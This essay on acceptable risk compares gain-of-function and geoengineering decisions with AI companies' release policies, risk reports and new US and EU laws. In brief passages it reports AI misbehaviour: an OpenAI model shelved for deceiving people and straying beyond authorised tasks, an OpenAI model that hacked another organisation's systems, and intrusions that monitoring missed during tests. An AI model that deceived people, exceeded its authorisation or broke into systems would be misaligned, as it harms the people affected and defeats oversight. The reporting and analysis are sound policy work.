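Gain-of-function research alters a virus so that, for example, it spreads more easily, often to learn which natural strains to prepare for. In 2011 two teams announced they had made a bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS while its biosecurity advisers considered the risks and benefits (NSABB 2016).

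Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of this work in one laboratory had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, calculated that a pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is about three million times Fouchier's figure.

NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment. Casagrande (2016) explains in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that his team spent eight months comparing altered viruses with natural ones. The team calculated the risk of accidents, made a partly numerical estimate of the risk of deliberate misuse, and assessed the benefits separately, but did not combine the results into one answer. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter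 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* of having less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and so examined only the chapter on accidents. According to NSABB, NIH commissioned a separate ethical analysis.

In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a requirement that a federal panel review the most dangerous proposals before NIH could fund them. The government did not publish the panel members' names, and the panel examined only a handful of projects. The government issued a broader policy in 2024. A year later, President Trump ordered its replacement and suspended the most dangerous federally funded work in the meantime.

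The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. It justifies the ban by stating that in some clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks, but gives no figures. For borderline projects, scientists and their institutions must write a risk-benefit assessment, and an independent body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. That body must include experts in fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement, but it does not have to include anyone who represents the public. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to put local residents on their own review committees.

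The American Society for Microbiology also appeals to benefits, but to oppose the ban. It says the ban will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The ban does not cover privately funded laboratories, and extending it to them would require a new law. It also excludes most research done purely on computers, even if that research produces designs for new pathogens. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed rules. Until those rules and the new review body are in place, the suspension also covers borderline projects.

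### Geoengineering tests that people refused

Opponents of geoengineering have stopped tests that posed almost no physical danger. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles that reflect sunlight. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to check its equipment, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology itself was too dangerous. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

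That same year, researchers from the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. The city council voted unanimously to stop them, even though the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk.

These objections make more sense when applied to where the research may lead. Wong notes in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that some philosophers argue research creates "institutional momentum" towards deployment, which would affect everyone. Under the Oxford Principles, a widely cited set of guidelines, researchers should notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" obtain their informed consent. Wong points out that nobody can ask future generations for consent, and that people cannot opt out of a changed climate.

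Wong also considers implied consent, the idea that people accept a new risk if they already accept another of similar size. But this requires comparing the two risks objectively, which nobody can do without knowing the probabilities, and it lets experts decide what other people have agreed to. He therefore warns against assuming that a project is illegitimate whenever individuals have not agreed to it. Someone who believes in representative government may think approval by legitimate institutions is enough.

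That leaves open who should approve a balloon flight over Saami land. Wong cites a proposal by the philosopher Kyle Whyte that early research which might affect Indigenous peoples' basic needs should begin only after a consent process under their own customary laws. On that view, Harvard should have approached the Saami before choosing the site. But a local veto can harm people elsewhere. A farmer in India whose crops are failing in the heat might want the research to continue, and neither the Saami Council nor the Alameda city council is accountable to her.

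### What decided each case

| Decision | Risk figure | What decided it | Who had no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity test | Three in a million, reported later and without a basis | Physicists' calculations and the war | Everyone outside the project |
| Gene splicing | None | A vote by scientists, then NIH rules | The public, except in places such as Cambridge |
| Brookhaven collider | Upper limits only, the weakest about one in 10,000 | Physicists' arguments that the danger was not real | The public and independent risk experts |
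| Virus research | Estimates millions of times apart | A review panel in 2017, then a presidential order | People in other countries |
| Geoengineering tests | Close to zero for the tests themselves | Local objections and a council vote | People elsewhere who might benefit |

Weighing benefits against risks did not settle any of these cases. At Trinity and Brookhaven, physicists argued that the catastrophe could not happen, which left no risk to weigh. For virus research, the government commissioned a full assessment of both but still had to decide by other means.

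Outsiders could stop a project mainly when researchers needed something from them, such as NIH funding or a launch site in Sweden. Their power to stop it had little to do with the size of the danger. A city council could stop researchers from spraying salt water, but nobody outside the bomb project had a chance to ask whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

The world's survival does not show that any of these decisions was sound. If someone took five independent gambles, each with a 10% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving all five would be 59%.

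Smaller disasters are more informative. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from about 1950, so many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident or an infected animal, but if a laboratory accident caused it, virus research has already led to millions of deaths.

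Commercial competition was also much weaker than it is in AI. The bomb project began as a race against Germany, but there was no commercial market for bombs. Biologists competed for discoveries in 1974, but the first company to sell the products of gene splicing was not founded until two years later. In geoengineering, a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022 without asking permission, and sold "cooling credits" to fund more. The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. When Berg and his colleagues stopped their experiments, they risked falling behind on some papers, whereas an AI company that pauses alone may lose its customers and investors to a rival within months.

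## How AI companies justify their releases

Anthropic cited this danger of falling behind rivals in February 2026, when it dropped its best-known safety promise. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Taken at face value, this commitment applied no matter how large a model's benefits were.

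### From a promise to pause to a comparison of benefits and costs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced an earlier promise with an argument about competition. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

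Anthropic therefore split its old commitments into two groups. It still promises to take some precautions, such as filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It now recommends that the whole industry take stronger precautions, such as security good enough to keep a hostile government from stealing a model, but it does not promise to take them alone.

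In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to make sure that, "from the perspective of the world at large", "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". This is an almost pure form of the aggregate benefit argument. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. It does not promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, the situation that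 worries most people.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, give the change a mixed review. Their first reaction was "rather negative". They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have caused an outcry, while a report that admits to a high risk and defends going ahead will attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies, many of which copied Anthropic's policy, will weaken their own.

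But they point out that the old promise was always conditional. A footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

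Williams and Freund see three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause, keep it but use the footnote, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, because a company that relied on the footnote would be tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They are right that an honest policy is better than a misleading one. The public now knows more about what Anthropic will do but is no better protected.

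### The reasoning in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They cover its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must say whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic compares threats by their expected damages, much as Häggström calculates expected deaths. It sometimes roughly estimates these damages, and sometimes reasons informally about which threats have "a combination of high likelihood and high potential damages".

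Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a longer argument, built on eight numbered claims, about models that might deliberately act against people's interests. As Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the company breaks each risk into three factors:

expected harm = chance that the fault exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

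For example, a 2% chance of a fault that would kill 100 million people, with safeguards that prevent 95% of the harm, gives 100,000 expected deaths. Anthropic states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers, calling the expected harm from known faults "low" and saying it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe and widespread faults that nobody has noticed. Benzinga (2026) reports Anthropic's overall conclusion that the models pass a "societal cost-benefit test".

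Readers cannot repeat that test, because they do not know whether "low" means a chance of one in a million or one in a thousand.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes health workers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who use Claude to fight an Ebola outbreak. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report in under an hour, down from up to a day. Security experts have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These are real achievements, but they came from existing models, which the health workers could go on using. They would justify the risk of a new model only if it could do much more than the existing ones.

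Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of Anthropic's reports but came to like them because the company reveals alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. For example, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company disclosed this 11-month gap in its safeguards and downgraded its February verdict. Anthropic had overestimated its safeguards in its first published assessment of the risks.

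Mowshowitz is less convinced by the argument for low risk. The argument relies partly on Anthropic's monitoring to catch a model that misbehaves, but that monitoring missed the intrusions into real companies' systems during tests. He also objects that ruling out the eight routes to disaster Anthropic lists does little to rule out others that nobody has thought of.

### Thresholds that change

Anthropic also sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger precautions. Until February 2026, one was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

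On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. It published a report on the model's risks anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a more demanding one, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic reworded the new threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold would not be crossed even if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, provided that other factors slowed progress enough to cancel out the gain.

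In November, the evaluation organisation METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but disagreed about whether they had crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they already had.

Five days later, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this claim on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what its current models had done. The day before, it had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

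Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that a company has a reason to deny crossing a threshold if crossing it forces a pause. This episode supports that argument, because Anthropic said openly that it had crossed a threshold that does not require a pause under version 3.4. But if a company can admit to crossing a threshold with few consequences, the threshold also does little to restrain it.

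Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a leading company to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to be careful with an obviously dangerous model even if it crosses none. He thinks the companies' recent release decisions have been good, but he complains that people in a hurry to release a product are good at finding reasons a rule should not apply.

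### The marginal risk argument

Anthropic's case against pausing on its own depends on distinguishing absolute risk, the total chance of catastrophe from an activity, from marginal risk, the part one company adds to what others would cause anyway. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy allows Anthropic to argue that its own risks look smaller beside "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies partly on this argument when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

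Suppose that one company developing AI alone would create a 6% risk of catastrophe, and that each of four more companies adds one percentage point, for a total of 10%. Each of the four can truthfully say that it adds only one percentage point. If the five companies are much alike, the first can say the same, because the other four would create a 9% risk without it. The shares they acknowledge add up to five percentage points, so no company takes responsibility for the other half of the risk.

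A company that counts only the risk it adds should also count only the benefit it adds, which is usually small because other companies would provide most of it anyway. Suppose the industry's work will eventually give everyone 20 more years of life, and the fifth company brings this forward by a month. About five million people die each month, so the earlier date would add about five days to the average person's life expectancy. If the company also adds one percentage point of extinction risk, that would take away about seven months. The fifth company should then stay out, even if the industry as a whole does more good than harm.

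The Dutch government made a similar argument about climate change, saying that the country's emissions were too small a share of the world's to matter much. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ordered it to cut them anyway, because every country is responsible for its own part. An AI company could reply that other countries do not necessarily burn more coal when the Netherlands burns less, whereas a careful AI company that stops may lose its customers and researchers to a careless one.

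That reply can be correct. In the illustration, suppose that if the careful company left, its rivals would have more money and no careful example to follow, and the total risk would rise from 10% to 12%. The company's presence would then lower the risk by two percentage points, and it should stay. Whether its departure would lower the total to 9% or raise it to 12% depends on what its rivals would do, which nobody can test.

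There is some evidence on each side. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on those frameworks. But the belief that someone else would handle AI worse has also helped create the race to develop it. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later disclosed in court, Sam Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. Five years later, several of its researchers left and founded Anthropic, partly over concerns about safety. Each new company could argue that it was more careful than earlier ones, and the number of companies in the race grew.

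### Frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large American developers base their frameworks mainly on thresholds. The table compares the main points of Anthropic's current policy with those of the frameworks the other three published in 2025.

| Company | Main test before a release | How rivals' conduct matters | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company judges that benefits justify the risks | It may count only the risk it adds | The chief executive and a safety officer |
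| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm from models above a capability threshold | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them | Company leaders, whom a board committee can overrule |
| Google DeepMind | Staff make an adequate safety case for each threshold the model reaches | It offers some protections only as recommendations for the whole industry | An internal governance body |
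| Meta | The model gives no significant help towards a catastrophe | Help that people can already get elsewhere counts for less | Senior executives |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a rival, it must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the decision, and judge that the change in safeguards will not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

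Google DeepMind reached the same conclusion about competition a year before Anthropic. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that some protections do society little good unless all the relevant companies adopt them.

Meta's threshold for stopping development depends on what other companies' models can do. Meta stops developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as an attack with an engineered virus, and the company cannot reduce the risk. If several companies have models that could each help with the attack, none of the models uniquely enables it, so the rule does not apply. Meta partly closes this gap with a separate rule against releasing models that give significant help.

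In their written policies, these three companies rely more on fixed limits than on weighing benefits. But the limits apply to what a model can do, and none of the companies states a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Someone at the company still has to decide when safeguards are sufficient or a safety case is adequate. If that person accepts a small remaining risk because the product is useful, the company has weighed benefits without having to record that it did. Anthropic, however, has to publish its reasoning on this point.

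### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI has also long defended releasing models early and often, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It tried a cautious form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing paragraphs. The company first published a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news. It released larger versions over nine months, ending with the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

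Altman made the general case for releasing AI gradually in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 essay. He argued that releasing a series of slightly better systems gives people time to understand them, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. If a company worked in secret and then released something far more powerful, people would not have that time, and the company would have learned little from real use. Altman added that the balance of benefits and harms might one day shift, in which case OpenAI would significantly change its plans.

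The argument for releasing AI systems gradually appeals to both net benefit and procedural legitimacy. Learning from mistakes makes later systems safer, and giving the public time to respond is part of a fair procedure. But the public can respond only after each release, and only to the systems it sees. If a company uses a much stronger model internally for months, it exposes people to whatever danger that model poses before they can respond.

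Gradual release can also speed up the whole industry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed out a competing product within months. ChatGPT's release gave society more warning of what AI could do, but it also shortened the time before the next system arrived.

### Amodei's essays

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has defended the company's approach in a series of essays, and his position changed during 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) described serious dangers but criticised people who had called for extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them". This puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day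 to greet another tree.

By September, Amodei wanted AI development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still begins with the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he concludes that AI is speeding up its own development, and that a future swarm of misbehaving AI agents could cause catastrophic damage. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments seek agreement with China. He also writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slower progress would leave time for public debate.

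Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. If so, the aggregate benefit argument supports delay, since a large reduction in extinction risk would outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime. But he fears that others would not wait, so his case for continuing depends much more on the marginal risk argument than on the cures.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that developers can make the risk very small by training and testing carefully, so how they build AI matters as much as whether they do. This fairly corrects calculations that treat the risk as fixed. But some risk remains, and somebody must still decide when it is small enough to accept. Amodei gives no figure for this.

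He also describes a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes others to behave better. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Any estimate of Anthropic's marginal risk should include that acceleration.

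Alongside the essay, Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting period for each model generation grossly inadequate. He calculates that if a loss of control is six generations away, the waiting periods add up to 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop the car. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

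Häggström supports a proposal called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended it. The fog comparison omits the other cars, which Amodei considers the decisive part of the problem. But a company that stopped and explained why might change what governments and other companies do, and a calculation that assumes their behaviour is fixed leaves out that possibility.

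Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its six-week delay. This is weak evidence of how investors would react to a two-year delay.

### A shelved model and a proposed limit

OpenAI showed clearer restraint in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model deceived people more often than OpenAI would accept and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

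OpenAI applied a standard and did not argue that the model's benefits made up for its faults. It survived the delay and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This is evidence against the claim that no company can hold back a product in a competitive market. It is weaker evidence that a company would hold one back for years, or when a rival was about to take the lead. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so it could have decided the other way.

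At the end of November, The Next Web reported, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. The developers would raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

A shared limit on model ability would answer the marginal risk argument, because no company would have to stop alone. Such a limit requires a measure of ability that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

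Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Companies also use reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks and can make them much more capable without making them better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning.

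Both sides were discussing how to measure the limit, which is a separate question from who should set it. An agreement among a few companies would leave out nearly everyone at risk. Even if Kaplan and Pachocki found a perfect measure, that would not meet Häggström's demand for the consent of most of the world's population.

### Asking the public

Companies have experimented with public input since 2023. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a small model to follow the resulting rules. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how its models should behave. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, and changed some of its rules in response. Meta has held discussions about chatbots with groups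 of citizens in several countries.

Anthropic later ran a much larger consultation for its Public Benefit Report, asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many hoped for more time away from work. These exercises can improve a product, but none of them let the public decide whether a company should release a dangerous model. They covered only how a model should behave or what people would like from it, and the largest included only people who already use Claude.

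### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. If the marginal risk argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This safeguard is sensible because it applies when executives have the strongest excuse for going ahead, but the executives also judge how large a part the argument plays.

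Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report. Version 3.4 requires a full outside review only if a report covers models past the research threshold and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. At least 200 employees see the complete reports, and staff can report violations anonymously.

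Outside reviewers can criticise Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. By then, customers had been using the models in question for months. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in October. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

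METR later received much wider access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers move faster, which may be true. Without that evidence, though, readers have to trust METR, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

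OpenAI's arrangement gives directors more power on paper. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt a release those leaders want. The committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance, and nobody outside the organisation elects its members.

Public pressure has not given outsiders a veto either. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking that has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The statement appeared the day before the company's initial public offering, which went ahead and raised more than $81 billion.

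Governments are the only outsiders that have forced a leading company to withdraw a model. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

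## How laws and regulators judge acceptable risk

When the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it published no standard for how much risk was too much. Older safety laws usually provide one. Some make officials compare benefits with costs, some set a fixed limit on risk, and some require companies to follow a procedure. Most AI laws now in force require a procedure and let companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

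### Cost-benefit review of regulations

Since 1981, US presidents have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations before issuing them. Under President Clinton's 1993 order, an agency must conclude that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and a White House office reviews the analysis. In these analyses, agencies put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. The Department of Transportation uses roughly $13 million per life saved, so it would value saving 100 lives a year at $1.3 billion a year.

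By this method, even a small reduction in extinction risk is worth a lot. If a rule lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe killing all 340 million Americans by one in a million, it would save 340 lives in expectation, worth about $4.4 billion. But the agency would have to defend the one-in-a-million figure, and nobody has good evidence for such figures.

White House guidance suggests a break-even analysis when an agency cannot measure a benefit. The agency calculates how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule, then argues that the real benefit is probably larger. The Department of Homeland Security has defended counter-terrorism rules this way because it could not estimate the probability of an attack.

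Cost-benefit review puts the burden of proof on regulators, who must justify restricting AI releases, while companies can release a model without a comparable analysis.

### Safety goals for nuclear plants

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals. One says that the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident, for people living near a plant, should be no greater than a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents. About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit was about one in two million a year. The commission also aims to keep serious damage to a reactor's core to less than once in 10,000 years of operation. It uses these goals to judge whether its rules are strict enough, and does not automatically close a plant that misses them.

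The benefits of a nuclear plant have little influence on the minimum safety standard it must meet. A federal court ruled in 1987 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure adequate protection of the public without considering cost, but may consider cost when it requires more protection than that. The owner of an unsafe plant could not justify keeping it open by the number of homes it heats.

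To check a plant against the goals, engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, then calculate how often those failures would combine to melt the core. This is difficult even with decades of records. Worldwide, five power reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates.

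### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug only if it has been properly tested and its benefits outweigh its risks. The company must test the drug in well-controlled trials that follow the rules on consent and ethics review. The FDA then weighs the benefits and risks for the patients who would take the drug, so it may accept severe side effects from a cancer drug that it would never accept from a headache pill.

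An AI regulator could require evidence of both safety and benefit before a release, as the FDA does for drugs. But patients can still refuse an approved drug, whereas an AI regulator would be accepting a catastrophic risk on everyone's behalf.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, whatever their benefits. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. They mostly judge for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) also finds this weakness in the legal literature. According to *The National Law Review*, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

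The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, but the Act does not specify how much may remain.

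The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance by other means. Each signatory writes its own criteria for accepting systemic risk, usually based on what a model can do. The criteria must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company adds a safety margin and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

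The Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. It also provides no way for benefits to offset a risk that fails the company's criteria. But a company that wanted to count benefits could write more permissive criteria.

The Commission can reject a company's judgment, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Outsiders have more power here than under the companies' own frameworks, although the company still makes the first decision and knows much more about the model.

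### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

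SB 53 does not limit how much risk a company may accept. If a company's framework accepted a 5% chance of catastrophe, the law would not stop the company from releasing a model with that risk. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, less than two months after the law took effect.

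New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the act's definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours, but the state's public records law does not cover the reports. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

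California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar ban in June 2025, but later amendments removed the ban. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. A ban on unreasonable risk would have left judges to decide how much risk is reasonable. In negligence cases, they often do this by comparing the likely harm with the cost of preventing it.

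*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends disclosure as a response to uncertainty. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose their evidence, and checks it. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules. This is sensible for harms that start small, but a catastrophe might happen before anyone has clear evidence of the risk.

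The evidence also has gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not apply when an OpenAI model hacked another organisation's systems. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. New York's law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so a company might not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody.

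Companies have resisted giving up the final decision on deployment. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to blocking models that fail independent safety tests, and could not say clearly how large the risk of catastrophe was (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*).

California may take more of the decision about acceptable risk away from companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It also recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI systems that design their own successors. These recommendations, made in November, are not yet law, although Newsom has signed bills to create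 a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

### Federal decisions in 2026

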